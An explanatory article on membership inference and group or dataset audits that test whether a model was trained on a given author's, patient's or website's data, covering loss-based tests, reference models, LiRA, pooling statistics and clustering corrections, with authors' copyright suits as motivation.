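# Auditing whether a model was trained on a given group of data

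## What the audit asks and how a single record is tested

A group audit is a statistical test of whether a machine-learning model was trained on data from a particular source, such as one author's books, one hospital's scans or one website's posts. Companies rarely disclose their training data, so outsiders have to infer from a model's behaviour whether given data was in its training set. Computer scientists call this *membership inference*. They developed it to test one record at a time, where a record is a single item of data such as a paragraph, post, image or recording. Group audits build on that test and use the same terms.

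In *why i sued anthropic*, the novelist Andrea Bartz describes searching for her name on August 19, 2023 in *The Atlantic*'s database of pirated books used to train generative AI. She found her debut novel, *The Lost Night*. The match shows that a collection used by developers contained a copy of the novel, but it can't show whether a specific model was trained on that copy. Other novelists have used a chatbot's output as evidence. Mona Awad and Paul Tremblay sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's summaries of their novels, which their complaint, quoted in Kirkus Reviews' *Authors Sue OpenAI Over Use of Their Books*, called "only possible if ChatGPT was trained on" those works. The law firm Cravath (2024), writing about the similar case *Silverman v. OpenAI*, pointed out that the training data may have contained accurate summaries by other people.

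Three publishers and the novelist Scott Turow sued Google in July 2026, alleging that it used books to train its Gemini models, as Katz (2026) reported in *Hachette, Scott Turow Sue Google for Using Books to Train AI*. In a case like this, the auditor is the rights holder or an expert acting for one, and the audited party is the developer. A patient might also ask whether a diagnostic model was trained on their data, and a regulator might use an audit to check a developer's declared data sources.

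### What training does to the loss

At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The loss at that point is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually follows. With natural logarithms, loss is measured in nats, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 nats and a probability of 0.25 gives 1.39. The loss on a record is the average over its tokens, so a low loss means the model predicts the text well.

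Training consists of many small corrections to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. For each batch of records the training program works out which direction of change would lower the loss on that batch, and moves the weights a short step that way:

new weights = old weights − η × (gradient of the loss on the batch)

Here η, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. The step makes the records in the batch slightly more probable under the model. Most of this increase is supposed to carry over to similar text, which is the purpose of training. Some of it is specific to the records in the batch, and membership inference tries to detect that part.

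Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured the size of this effect directly. They used OLMo 2 1B, a one-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI, which has published the training data and the order in which the model processed it. They repeated a late training stage of 50 billion tokens, replacing a small part of the official data with one document, chosen by coin flip, from each of 7,814 pairs matched for source, length and difficulty. The institute's own run, identical apart from the substitutions, served as the control. Among 4,832 pairs that were new to the model, one exposure raised the inserted document's log-likelihood by 0.0221 nats per token relative to its partner's, making a typical token about 2% more probable. The effect was small but consistent, with the inserted document gaining more than its partner in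 85.4% of pairs.

The most basic single-record test sets a threshold on the loss and classifies every record below it as a member of the training set. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) showed in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* that this test can be very unreliable. They trained an image classifier on half of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, and used the test to distinguish that half from the other. It was right about 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time for the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which should be the most likely members. The 1% with the highest loss were all non-members, as the test predicted.

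A record's loss is hard to interpret because it depends far more on how difficult the record is to predict than on whether the model trained on it. A page of stock dialogue can have a low loss under a model that never trained on it, while a page in an invented dialect can still have a high loss after training.

### Error rates, p-values and AUC

A *membership score* is a number computed from the model's response to a record, meant to be higher for records the model trained on. One example is the negative of the loss. The *null hypothesis* is the claim the auditor tries to refute, here that the record was not in the training data.

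Suppose an auditor tries out a score on a model whose training data is public. Five pages from the training data score 9, 7, 5, 4 and 2. Nine pages outside it score 8, 6, 3, 1, 0, −1, −2, −3 and −4. If the auditor flags every page that scores above 5, the flagged pages include two of the five training pages, a *true positive rate* of 40%, and two of the nine other pages, a *false positive rate* of 22%. Raising the threshold to 8 removes both false positives but also one of the two correct detections, which lowers the true positive rate to 20%.

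The *AUC*, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate, summarises the test's performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a random trained-on record scores higher than a random unseen one. The example has 5 × 9 = 45 such pairs, and the trained-on page scores higher in 37 of them, so the AUC is 0.82, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

Suppose a disputed page has a score of 7. The *p-value* is the probability of a score at least this high if the null hypothesis is true. If the disputed page is also unseen and of the same kind as the nine unseen pages, it is equally likely to have any rank among the ten. Two of the ten score 7 or more (the disputed page and the page with score 8), so the p-value is 0.2. Even a score of 50 would only lower it to 0.1. To report a p-value of 0.01 with this method, an auditor needs at least 99 unseen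 pages.

A test with a respectable AUC can still be useless. Carlini and colleagues object that AUC averages over false positive rates that nobody would accept in practice, and they recommend reporting the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1% or lower. Even at a low false positive rate, most flags can be wrong if members are rare among the records tested. Banaei and colleagues' main score caught 3.8% of members at a false positive rate of 1%. Applied to 100,000 documents of which 200 are members, a test with those rates would flag about 8 members and about 1,000 non-members. If half the documents were members, 79% of the flags would be correct.

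### Shadow models and reference models

*Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) replaced the fixed threshold with a trained classifier. The tester first trains several *shadow models* to imitate the target, using data the tester knows. The tester then queries each shadow model with records from inside and outside its training set and labels each output "in" or "out". The classifier learns from these labelled outputs to tell the two kinds apart, and the tester applies it to the target's outputs. On classifiers that Google's and Amazon's cloud services had trained on 10,000 shopping records, the method reached median accuracies of 94% and 74% respectively. These results made the field well known, but they come from small models that fitted their training data closely and are weak evidence about today's language models.

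An auditor can correct for a record's difficulty with a *reference model*, which did not train on the suspect data. Its loss measures how hard the record is to predict without training on it. The simplest corrected score is the reference model's loss minus the target's loss. A page of stock dialogue has a low loss under both models, so its score stays near zero, but a page that only the target trained on should have a positive score.

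The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) of Carlini and colleagues combines the two ideas. For a given record, the tester trains many shadow models, half with the record in their training data and half without, and notes how confident each one is about the record's correct label. The tester converts a confidence p to log(p / (1 − p)), because a bell curve fits that quantity well, and fits one curve to the "in" models and one to the "out" models. The score is the ratio

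Λ = (density of the target's value under the "in" curve) / (density under the "out" curve)

If the "out" models average 2.0 and the "in" models 3.0, both with a standard deviation of 0.5, a target value of 2.9 is about five times as likely under the "in" curve. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test catches more members at the same false positive rate than one based on this ratio, provided that the two distributions are known exactly. In practice they are estimated. An *offline* version needs less compute because it trains only the "out" models and measures how unlikely the target's confidence would be if the record were unseen.

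With 256 shadow models and a false positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA caught 8.4% of the CIFAR-10 training images, while the loss threshold caught almost none. *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (Niu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) refines the method by comparing a record's ratio with the ratios of many records outside the training data, turning each comparison into a p-value and combining the p-values. It reports true positive rates over 25% better than those of strong earlier methods when false positives must be rare. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that LiRA's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, drops substantially from near-perfect when developers have taken ordinary measures against overfitting and only a realistic minority of the tested records are members. It recommends using LiRA to rank records by risk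 and warns against trusting the small set of records flagged in a single run.

### What the auditor can see

The choice of test depends on the auditor's access to the model. With *black-box* access, the auditor sees only the model's outputs, which for a chatbot means generated text. *Grey-box* access adds probabilities or losses, and *white-box* access adds the weights and the model's internal activity.

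Papers use the term "black-box" differently. Shokri and colleagues, like Niu and colleagues, call a model black-box even when it returns a probability for each class. For language models, it is more useful to reserve the term for access to text alone, since commercial interfaces typically return nothing else, as Yi and Li (2026) note in *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild*. A loss threshold, a reference correction and LiRA all need at least grey-box access to the target. To use LiRA, an auditor also needs enough money and knowledge of the developer's training recipe to train models like the target.

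### How well single-record tests work on language models

The earlier successes involved models trained on a small dataset for many passes. Developers commonly train large language models with a single pass over hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens, so each record has only a slight influence on the model. Many of the higher scores in older papers also came from comparing texts from different dates, which differ whether or not a model trained on them.

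*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoided that problem by taking a model partway through training. It used text the model had already processed as members and text the model had not yet reached in the same shuffled order as non-members. On Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, six common tests scored AUCs between 0.49 and 0.51, indistinguishable from guessing.

The tests do somewhat better on larger models and other kinds of data. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) ran 18 tests on OLMo 2 models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, with members and non-members matched for vocabulary and, where possible, for quality and date. The best tests averaged 0.68. One of these, among the oldest, uses the model's loss on a text, corrected for how far a file compressor can shrink that text. On data from the main pre-training stage, the 14 applicable tests that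 need no labelled examples averaged 0.55. The more effective tests averaged 0.86 on curated mathematics problems and 0.59 on everything else. Results improved little with model size beyond 13 billion parameters. The leading commercial models are much larger than these, so the figures are only a guide to how the tests would perform on them.

Weak tests could be to blame. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) examined this possibility in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained over 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters and ran LiRA with 128 reference models per attack. After one pass over the data, the AUC was between 0.547 and 0.699, depending on the model. The stronger test therefore finds a modest signal, but no novelist and few regulators could afford to run it on a commercial model. Repeating the data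 made more difference. Training a 44-million-parameter model twice on half the data instead of once on all of it raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744.

The experiment of Banaei and colleagues comes closest to separating the quality of the test from the strength of the signal. Tests without a reference model scored at most 0.566. Using an earlier checkpoint of the same model as the reference gave 0.603, and using a model the institute had trained on the same data in a different order gave 0.745. A run that differed only in the inserted documents, which no real auditor could have, gave 0.767. Even with that reference, the test detected only 3.8% of members at a 1% false positive rate. Dividing each score by an estimate of its own noise raised that to 8.8%.

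A better reference would not close the gap, because the gain from training varies so much between documents. Its standard deviation across pairs was 0.0309 nats per token, larger than the average effect of 0.0221. Documents inserted in the first 4,000 of nearly 24,000 updates also lost most of their effect, keeping at most 21% of its peak by the end of the stage. The further training that turns a base model into an assistant left 89% of the average effect in place.

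Single-record tests work better in some cases. For short, formulaic posts from the question-and-answer network StackExchange, Banaei and colleagues detected 52% of members at a 1% false positive rate, given the near-perfect reference and a threshold set on similar posts. Records are also easier to detect when they are repeated in the training data. For scientific papers, detection at the same false positive rate rose from 6% after one exposure to 41% after four and 79% after eight, although these percentages are rough because there were only about 100 pairs at each repeated level. A novel that appears in the training data many times is therefore a much better candidate for these tests than one that appears once.

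### Privacy attack and provenance audit

Most of these methods come from privacy research, where they are called attacks. In an example from Shokri and colleagues, someone who learns that a patient's clinical record was used to train a model associated with a disease may learn that the patient has the disease. Such an attacker can ignore all but the easiest targets, because a few confident identifications are enough to do harm, and doesn't have to convince anyone else.

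A provenance audit checks where a model's training data came from, using the same scores and likelihood ratios. But its result goes to a judge, a regulator or the developer, any of whom can ask how often the procedure would wrongly implicate a developer who had never used the data. Before running the test, the auditor therefore needs to choose the score and threshold and show the false positive rate on comparable records known to be outside the training data.

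The requirement is hard to meet for single documents. Banaei and colleagues tried a procedure designed to keep the expected share of false accusations at 5%, on a pool in which half the documents were members. Using the plain reference score, they identified no members, and using the noise-adjusted score, they identified 54 of 4,832. But a novelist in Bartz's position seldom needs a verdict on one page. Her claim concerns her books as a whole, so an auditor can pool the weak evidence from many pages.

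## Defining the group and what counts as use

Before pooling pages, an auditor has to decide which pages belong together. For Bartz, the group could be her debut novel, all her novels or everything she has published. A model trained only on her essays has used some of her published work but none of her novels, so the correct answer depends on which group the auditor chooses.

The material an auditor needs also depends on what counts as use, because "Did the model use my data?" can mean several things. Nearly all of these meanings also require comparison data, which are similar records that the model did not train on.

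| Question | What the auditor must hold | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Did the model train on these exact records? | The records themselves | A patient's ten X-rays and their diagnoses |
| Did it train on any data from this person or organisation? | Typical records from the source, which need not be the ones in the training data | New handwriting samples from someone whose old ones a developer may have collected |
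| Did it train on any record within a described range? | A description of the range and a way to collect or generate records in it | All photos of one person |
| Did it train on this dataset as a whole? | The dataset, or a representative part of it | A hospital's table of blood test results |
| How much of the dataset did it train on? | The dataset, plus data of known status to calibrate the estimate | A publisher's catalogue, of which a developer may have used a tenth |
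| Did it learn about this person from any source? | A name and a few facts, but no records | A private individual whom other people mention in posts |

A group of exact records can be small. For models that process images and text together, *Membership Inference Attacks Against Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that 5 to 10 items, such as one patient's X-rays and diagnoses, are sometimes enough for an audit.

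A definition of use that covers only exact records leaves out altered copies. Developers often flip, crop or recolour images before training on them, so a model may never have processed the original file. Tao and Shokri (2024), in *Range Membership Inference Attacks*, found that testing mirror images in place of the originals lowered the AUC of a single-record test by 20%. An auditor who wants altered copies to count as use should say so before running the test.

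Tables of data raise the same problem in a stronger form. A tabular foundation model trains on many tables, then predicts missing values in a table it has never seen. Its developer may take subsets of a table's rows or change which column the model predicts. Wahdany, Cresswell and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models*, therefore treat the whole table as one unit and compute a single set of scores for it. An outside auditor needs the suspect table and some tables that the model did not train on, which can be unreleased or randomly generated. The auditor can then check whether the model responds unusually to the suspect table. A developer auditing its own model also has tables from the training data, so it can train a classifier on both kinds of table.

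The question about a person in the table's last row comes from Zhu and Yang's *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026). They prompt a chatbot with a name and a few clues, then classify its answers. The AUC reached 0.97 for people and was lower for organisations. But a chatbot can learn much about a novelist from reviews and interviews without training on her novels, so a positive result only weakly supports a copyright claim. Their theoretical analysis also assumes that the model has no search tools and never produces a true fact about someone absent from its training data.

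### Testing for a source without its training records

People seldom know which of their records a developer collected. *Subject Membership Inference Attacks in Federated Learning* (Suri, Kanani and colleagues, 2022) avoids this problem by defining membership in terms of a person's distribution, which describes the records that person tends to produce and how often. A novelist's distribution would cover the kinds of passages she writes, and her published pages would be samples from it.

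Suppose S₀ is a set of people that does not include the person of interest, s, and S₁ is the same set with s added. The training data came from one of two distributions:

D₀ = the union of the distributions of everyone in S₀

D₁ = the union of the distributions of everyone in S₁

The auditor receives a model and has to decide whether its training data came from D₀ or D₁. This requires samples from s's distribution, but they need not be the ones in the training data. Suri and colleagues call this *subject membership inference*. A more common name for a group audit that uses fresh records from a source is *user inference*.

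Hartmann, Meynent and colleagues (2022), in *Distribution inference risks*, independently proposed nearly the same definition under the name *distributional membership inference*. Each of n parties, which can be people or organisations, contributes a dataset sampled from its own distribution. The training set contains either all n datasets or all except the one from the party in question. In their example, someone who wants to know whether an acquaintance is in a database of cancer patients won't have that person's weight and blood pressure on particular days, but can estimate typical values from appearance and fitness.

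Claimants often lack the exact records they suspect were used, but have similar ones. A patient may have recent scans but not the ones a hospital passed on years ago, and a company may have this year's customer emails but not the archive a contractor leaked. Under the distributional definitions, both can still run an audit.

Some user-level definitions require the auditor to have a user's actual training records. *Privacy Risks in Time Series Forecasting* (2025) defines a game in which a challenger assigns whole users to the training set, then gives the auditor a collection of records from a user either inside or outside that set. If the user is in the set, the collection is the user's data that the model trained on. The auditor can draw more records from the population, but not from that user. This definition fits a claimant with a complete archive better than one who can only supply new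 examples.

### The source must differ from all others

A test that uses typical records can answer the question about a party only if no other party has the same distribution, as Hartmann and colleagues state explicitly. If two hospitals use the same scanners and report templates and treat similar patients, an audit with fresh scans can show at most that the model trained on scans of that kind, not which hospital supplied them.

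Exact matches are rare, but partial overlap is common and can mislead. Some of the documents that Banaei and colleagues inserted in their experiment were research papers from arXiv. Other arXiv papers that they never inserted also became more probable, by 0.0421 nats per token relative to the control model. Inserting a paper raised its probability by a further 0.0232 nats per token on average. An auditor with only a scientist's newer papers could therefore see a clear gain and attribute it to the scientist's work, even if the model had trained only on other people's papers. Banaei and colleagues could separate the two effects because they left out a similar partner for each inserted paper.

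The model also has to rely on whatever distinguishes the sources. Hartmann and colleagues tested this with artificial data consisting of 512 records from each of four parties. Each record had a label and two inputs. The first input influenced the label in the same way for all parties, while the second was merely correlated with it, more closely for some parties than for others. An attack that tried to tell whether the fourth party had contributed did much worse against a model that used only the first input, because the second was what distinguished the parties.

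The attack still did better than guessing against this model. Hartmann and colleagues attribute this to the size of the training set, because leaving out one party made the set a quarter smaller and the model's estimates less precise. If an experiment only removes a party's records, an attack can therefore succeed by detecting how much data the model trained on. Replacing those records with the same number from someone else would avoid this.

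### Experiments on handwriting and Shakespeare

In federated learning, several organisations train a model together without pooling their data. A person's records may be spread over several of the organisations, but the question is still whether the model trained on them. Suri and colleagues proposed two tests for this setting, both of which use the model's loss on samples from the person.

The *loss-threshold* test counts the samples that the model predicts well:

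c = number of the person's samples with a loss of at most λ

It classifies the person as a member if c is high enough. The *loss-across-rounds* test adds up the losses on all the person's samples after each round of training, then counts the rounds in which the total fell. It does this because the loss on data similar to the training data should keep falling after the loss on other data levels off. The test requires a copy of the model from every round, which participants in federated learning have but outsiders normally lack. It performed only slightly better than the loss-threshold test, so an outsider loses little by having only the final model.

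For both tests, the auditor sets the thresholds using people whose membership is already known. The number of such people mattered in the main experiment, which used FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten digits and letters from 3,500 writers, with about 140 images per writer. Suri and colleagues made 1,750 of the writers members. They trained an image classifier on half of each member's images and kept the other half for the audit.

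They measured success with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall (another name for the true positive rate):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

When half the people are members, a test that flags everyone has an F1 of 0.67 (precision 0.5, recall 1), so scores should be compared with 0.67 rather than zero. The audit reached an F1 of at least 0.85 using images the model had never trained on and 100 writers of known membership. F1 was about 0.8 with five such writers, and close to guessing with one. Having the exact training images helped only a little. The audit also worked well when the model had trained for only two rounds and had not yet overfitted, which suggests that the audit relied more on each writer's style than on memorised images.

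These results are good evidence that an auditor can detect a source without having the training records, but they would not justify an accusation. For one federated model, Suri and colleagues report a recall of 0.89 and an accuracy of 0.82. With equal numbers of members and non-members, these figures imply that the test flagged about a quarter of the writers who had contributed nothing. A stricter threshold would reduce these errors but miss more members. An outsider may also have difficulty finding even five confirmed members, because their dispute with the developer is usually about who was in the training data.

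The tests failed on dialogue from Shakespeare's plays. Suri and colleagues treated 660 characters as separate people, put half of them in the training data and trained a model to predict the next letter. The tests' accuracy was 0.50 on lines held back from training, and the model's losses were almost identical for characters in the training data and characters left out. Their explanation is that the characters presumably use letters in much the same way, so the model has nothing distinctive to learn from any one of them. This may be only part of the reason, because accuracy was just 0.51 even with the exact training lines, which suggests that the model had also memorised very little of any particular line.

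To study the effect of similarity more systematically, the researchers generated artificial people in 720 configurations. The audit did no better than guessing in half of them, and its highest F1 score was about 0.95. People were easier to tell apart when their records had more features. When each organisation held data on only a few people, the audit was harder with more people in total, probably because their distributions overlapped more. The auditor in these simulations already knew whether many of the people's data had been used for training, so the scores are closer to an upper limit than to what a claimant could expect.

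### Held-in and held-out groups

To measure how often a group audit is wrong, researchers need groups for which they know whether the data was used in training. Before training, they usually assign each user to be either *held-in*, contributing to the training data, or *held-out*, contributing nothing. Splitting individual records at random would put almost every user in both sets. For example, a patient labelled as a non-member would have other notes in the training data, and a correct detection of that patient would count as a false positive.

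For user inference, researchers also split each held-in user's records, training the model on one part and keeping the rest for the test. Xu and Li (2022), in *Data Origin Inference in Machine Learning*, use both kinds of split, which produces three sets of records:

- records of held-in users that the model trained on
- other records of held-in users
- records of held-out users

If training records score higher than other records from the same users, this indicates that the model memorised exact records. If untrained records from held-in users score higher than those from held-out users, the model has learned something about the users themselves. An audit with fresh records depends entirely on this second difference.

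A design that suits one question can be useless for another. *Scalable next-scale autoregression for medical image generation across anatomical regions* (2026) describes a test of whether a model had trained on an individual slice of a medical scan. It compares each training slice with a nearby slice from the same case that was not in the training data, giving 43,828 pairs. The pairing is sensible because neighbouring slices show nearly the same anatomy, but both slices belong to a patient whose images are in the training data. The result therefore doesn't show how well the test would identify which patients contributed data.

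### Choosing the boundary

Hospital records form nested groups, since each patient has one or more admissions and each admission produces several notes. Jagannatha, Rawat and Yu (2021), in *Membership Inference Attack Susceptibility of Clinical Language Models*, assigned 70% of patients to the training set and 30% to the test set. They averaged the loss over each group and classified the group as a member if its average was below the model's mean training loss. The gap between the true and false positive rates was smallest for single text samples, larger for admissions and largest for patients.

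Mireshghallah, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Privacy Risks of Masked Language Models Using Membership Inference Attacks*, found a similar pattern with a model trained on MIMIC-III, a public database of about 1.2 million notes from 46,520 patients. Using the loss alone, the AUC rose from 0.662 for one sample to 0.915 for all of a patient's notes. With a reference model, it rose from 0.900 to 0.992. These figures assume that the auditor has the notes the model trained on, so they don't show how well a patient could detect training using newer notes. When the held-out patients came from a different collection of medical notes, the loss alone gave a patient-level AUC of 1.000, probably in part because the two collections differ in ways unrelated to training.

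Defining the group more broadly gives the auditor more evidence, but the result may not address the claim in dispute. If a patient agreed to research on one hospital admission but not another, a result for all of the patient's records doesn't settle whether the hospital broke the agreement. Similarly, if a novelist sues over one book and the audit pools it with her interviews, a positive result could come from the interviews, which may be freely available online. The group should include only the data the claim covers, even if that leaves less to test.

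Many records also belong to more than one natural group. Xu and Li distinguish the person who generates a record from the subject it describes. A restaurant review belongs both to its writer and to the restaurant. With access to the model's internal activity, their method was 98.96% accurate at identifying whether a writer's Yelp reviews were in the training data, compared with 91.89% for a business's reviews. A writer's reviews probably have more in common than reviews of one business by many people. For the same reason, a web domain can be a poor group to test, even though it is easy to list. A news site may publish hundreds of writers alongside agency stories that also appear elsewhere, and a forum's posts may have little in common except the site they appear on.

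Shared text can blur any of these boundaries. Jagannatha and colleagues note that hospital records contain standard instructions and copied passages, so nearly identical text appears in the records of patients on both sides of the split. They suggest this is one reason grouping the records increased leakage less than theory allows. An auditor can remove such passages from the suspect set before scoring it, but near-duplicates elsewhere in the training data remain a problem.

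Auditors should define the group before looking at any scores. Suppose an auditor tests Bartz's debut, all her novels and everything she has published, each at a false positive rate of 5%, and reports whichever result is positive. The chance of a false positive could then be as high as 15%.

### Range membership inference

Sometimes a claimant can describe the relevant records without having them. Tao and Shokri's *range membership inference* asks whether the training data contains at least one record within a given range. A range has a centre x, a measure of distance d and a radius ε:

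R = {x′ : d(x′, x) ≤ ε}

The range includes every possible record x′ that is close enough to x. The distance can be how many words differ between two sentences, or can depend on who appears in a photo. If the range is, say, "all photos of Alice", the question becomes a form of user inference. The answer is yes whether the model trained on one photo of Alice or a hundred.

The auditor collects or generates some records in the range, gives each a membership score with an ordinary single-record test, discards some of the scores, and averages the rest. For real records, Tao and Shokri discard the lowest scores, which are more likely to come from records unlike anything in the training data. For generated records, they discard the highest, because artificial examples can score highly just by being unusual.

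A test of the method used CelebA, a collection of 202,599 photos of 10,177 celebrities. For each of the first 5,090 celebrities, half the photos went into the training data of a model that predicts facial attributes, and the auditor used the other half. The remaining celebrities were held out. Combining all the available photos of a person raised the AUC by 4.1 or 5.4 percentage points over testing a single photo, depending on the membership score. Celebrities with more photos in the training data were generally easier to detect.

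The improvement disappeared at low false positive rates, where an audit would need it most. At a rate of 1%, the range test detected between 1.1% and 1.4% of the celebrities in the training data, hardly better than chance and slightly worse than the single-photo test. Tao and Shokri present the experiments as a proof of concept and caution against judging the methods by these figures, but the figures still matter to a claimant who has to convince a court.

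The width of the range also affects the result. In one experiment, a range contained every sentence that differed from a given news sentence by up to eight words. The auditor tested 50 of the millions of such sentences. When a range grows without taking in more training records, the auditor's sample is less likely to include or resemble one, and Tao and Shokri found that accuracy fell. A wide range is also harder to tie to the claimant. Many people could have written a sentence within eight words of "The company did not immediately respond to a request for comment", so finding one in the training data would not show that it came from a particular newspaper.

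## Why a group can be detected when its single records cannot

Training on a group of records can make the group detectable in two ways. First, the model improves slightly on individual records, and these small gains add up over a large group. Second, the model learns what a source's records have in common, such as a novelist's style. An audit that uses fresh records from the source relies only on this second effect.

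### Pooling many weak scores

Audits of collections often score each record with a single-record test and then combine the results, as *Privacy Risks in Time Series Forecasting* notes. Suppose an auditor has scores for n records in a suspect set and n in a comparison set. Scores vary widely within each set, and training has raised those in the suspect set by an average of d standard deviations. Averaging n independent scores divides their standard deviation by √n, so the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of √(2/n). Dividing the expected difference by this gives

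z = d / √(2/n) = d × √(n/2)

The larger z is, the harder it is to put the difference down to chance. Quadrupling the number of records doubles z, because the noise halves while the average effect of training stays the same.

If the scores in both sets follow bell curves of equal width, d also determines the AUC of the single-record test:

AUC = Φ(d/√2)

Here Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below x. In the experiment of Banaei and colleagues, the plain loss had an AUC of 0.519. An AUC of 0.52 corresponds to a d of about 0.07, so with 1,000 records on each side the auditor can expect a z of about 1.6 and a p-value of about 0.06. An AUC of 0.55, the average that Shi and colleagues found on data from the main pre-training stage, corresponds to a d of about 0.18. With the same number of records, z is about 4.0 and the p-value about 0.00004. Neither test is much use on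 a single record, but the one with an AUC of 0.55 would give strong evidence about a group of this size.

These are typical results, and z varies from audit to audit with a standard deviation of about 1, so an auditor needs some margin. To have an 80% chance of a p-value below 0.05, the auditor needs about 390 records on each side at an AUC of 0.55 and 2,460 at 0.52. For the same chance of a p-value below 0.001, the numbers rise to about 980 and 6,150.

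Banaei and colleagues measured the gain from pooling. With their near-perfect reference model, the AUC rose from 0.767 for single documents to 0.949 when they compared the average scores of 10 members and 10 non-members, and to 0.990 with 20 of each. When they compared each member with its matched partner, 13 pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting training at the 5% significance level. Reaching that chance took 14 pairs with the model trained on the same data in a different order, and 87 with the earlier checkpoint.

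Starting from 0.767, the bell-curve formula predicts an AUC of 0.989 for ten documents, somewhat higher than the measured 0.949. This is probably because scores vary much more for some kinds of document than for others, so they don't follow a single bell curve.

Pooling can't help if d is zero, and it makes any difference between the two sets easier to detect, including one caused by a badly chosen comparison set. Suppose the comparison pages are slightly harder to predict than the suspect pages, and score 0.1 standard deviations lower for that reason alone. The auditor would expect a z of 2.2 with 1,000 records in each set and 7.1 with 10,000, even if the model had trained on neither set.

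### Records from the same book

The formula for z assumes that the records are independent. Paragraphs from one book share a style, a subject and a cast of characters, so their scores tend to be high or low together. The *intra-cluster correlation* ρ measures how strongly. It is 0 if two paragraphs from the same book are no more alike in score than two from different books, and 1 if all the paragraphs in a book have the same score. Survey statisticians correct for this with the *design effect*:

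design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

effective sample size = n / design effect

Here m is the number of records per book. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends the same correction for AI safety tests, whose prompts are often variations on a few templates.

If the 1,000 paragraphs on each side come from 10 books, with 100 from each, and ρ is 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95. Each side's 1,000 paragraphs then count as about 168 independent ones.

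| AUC of the single-record test | d | 1,000 independent paragraphs a side | 10 books of 100 paragraphs a side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 0.07 | z = 1.6, p = 0.06 | z = 0.7, p = 0.26 |
| 0.55 | 0.18 | z = 4.0, p = 0.00004 | z = 1.6, p = 0.05 |
| 0.60 | 0.36 | z = 8.0, p below 10⁻¹⁵ | z = 3.3, p = 0.0005 |

At an AUC of 0.55, a correlation as small as 0.05 can turn strong evidence into a borderline result. Testing more paragraphs from the same books would hardly help, because the effective sample size can't exceed the number of books divided by the correlation, which is 200 here. Spreading the 1,000 paragraphs over 100 books would raise the effective sample size to about 690 and z to 3.3.

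This limits what a claimant with one book can show. If ρ is 0.05, a single book never provides more evidence than 20 independent paragraphs would. With 1,000 paragraphs from Bartz's debut and a test with an AUC of 0.55, the expected z is only about 0.8, even if the auditor has unlimited comparison books. The auditor would need a stronger test, or comparison text so similar to the novel that the differences between books largely cancel out.

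Banaei and colleagues found a similar limit within single documents. For research papers of at least 4,096 tokens, scoring the first 16 tokens gave an AUC of 0.587, scoring the first 4,096 gave 0.726, and scoring the rest of each paper added only 0.003. Random variation between tokens accounted for only 9% of the variance between pairs of papers. Most of the remainder came from differences between whole papers, which extra text from the same paper can't average out. An auditor who cuts one paper into 50 passages therefore gets much less evidence than 50 separate records would provide.

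The size of the correction depends on the text and the score. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) measured it for a score computed on 14,041 sentences from CoNLL-2003, a standard collection of news articles. Drawing whole articles instead of separate sentences reduced the effective sample size by a factor of 1.6 to 3.1, depending on the threshold. An auditor should therefore estimate the correlation from the membership scores themselves rather than reuse a figure from another study.

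*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends *clustered standard errors*, which do this automatically. They treat a cluster as one observation when its scores are perfectly correlated, and they match ordinary standard errors when the scores are uncorrelated. A simpler option is to average the scores for each book and compare the 10 suspect averages with the 10 comparison averages. In the example with an AUC of 0.55, a t-test, which allows for the small number of books, gives a p-value of about 0.06.

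### The linear-model theorems

*Dataset Inference* (Maini, Yaghini and Papernot, 2021) proved for a simple classifier that a group test can succeed where single-record tests fail. The paper aimed to help a company show that a rival had copied its model or training data, and it also tried the method on image classifiers. *Dataset inference* is now a common name for group audits that use a statistical test to compare the membership scores of a suspect set with those of a comparison set.

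In the paper's theoretical setting, each record has a label of +1 or −1. The label fully determines some of the record's features, and the other D features are random noise with variance σ². The classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and predicts the label from the sign of the total. Training starts with all weights at zero and goes through N records once, adding each record's features, multiplied by its label, to the weights. The membership score is the *prediction margin*, which is the classifier's total multiplied by the correct label. It is high when the classifier predicts the correct label with high confidence.

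After training, the weights on the noise features are the sum of the noise in all N records, each multiplied by its label. If the classifier then scores one of those records, the record's noise meets its own copy in the weights, which adds Dσ² to the margin on average. An unseen record has no copy there, so it gains nothing on average. For both kinds of record, the noise from all the other records makes the margin vary randomly, with a standard deviation of about √(ND) × σ². The difference in standard deviations is therefore

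d = Dσ² / (√(ND) × σ²) = √(D/N)

As the training set grows, d shrinks towards zero and a single-record test becomes no better than guessing. Now suppose the owner tests all N training records against N unseen ones. Putting this d into the pooling formula gives

z = √(D/N) × √(N/2) = √(D/2)

A larger training set weakens the signal in each record, but the owner has proportionally more records to pool, so the two effects cancel out.

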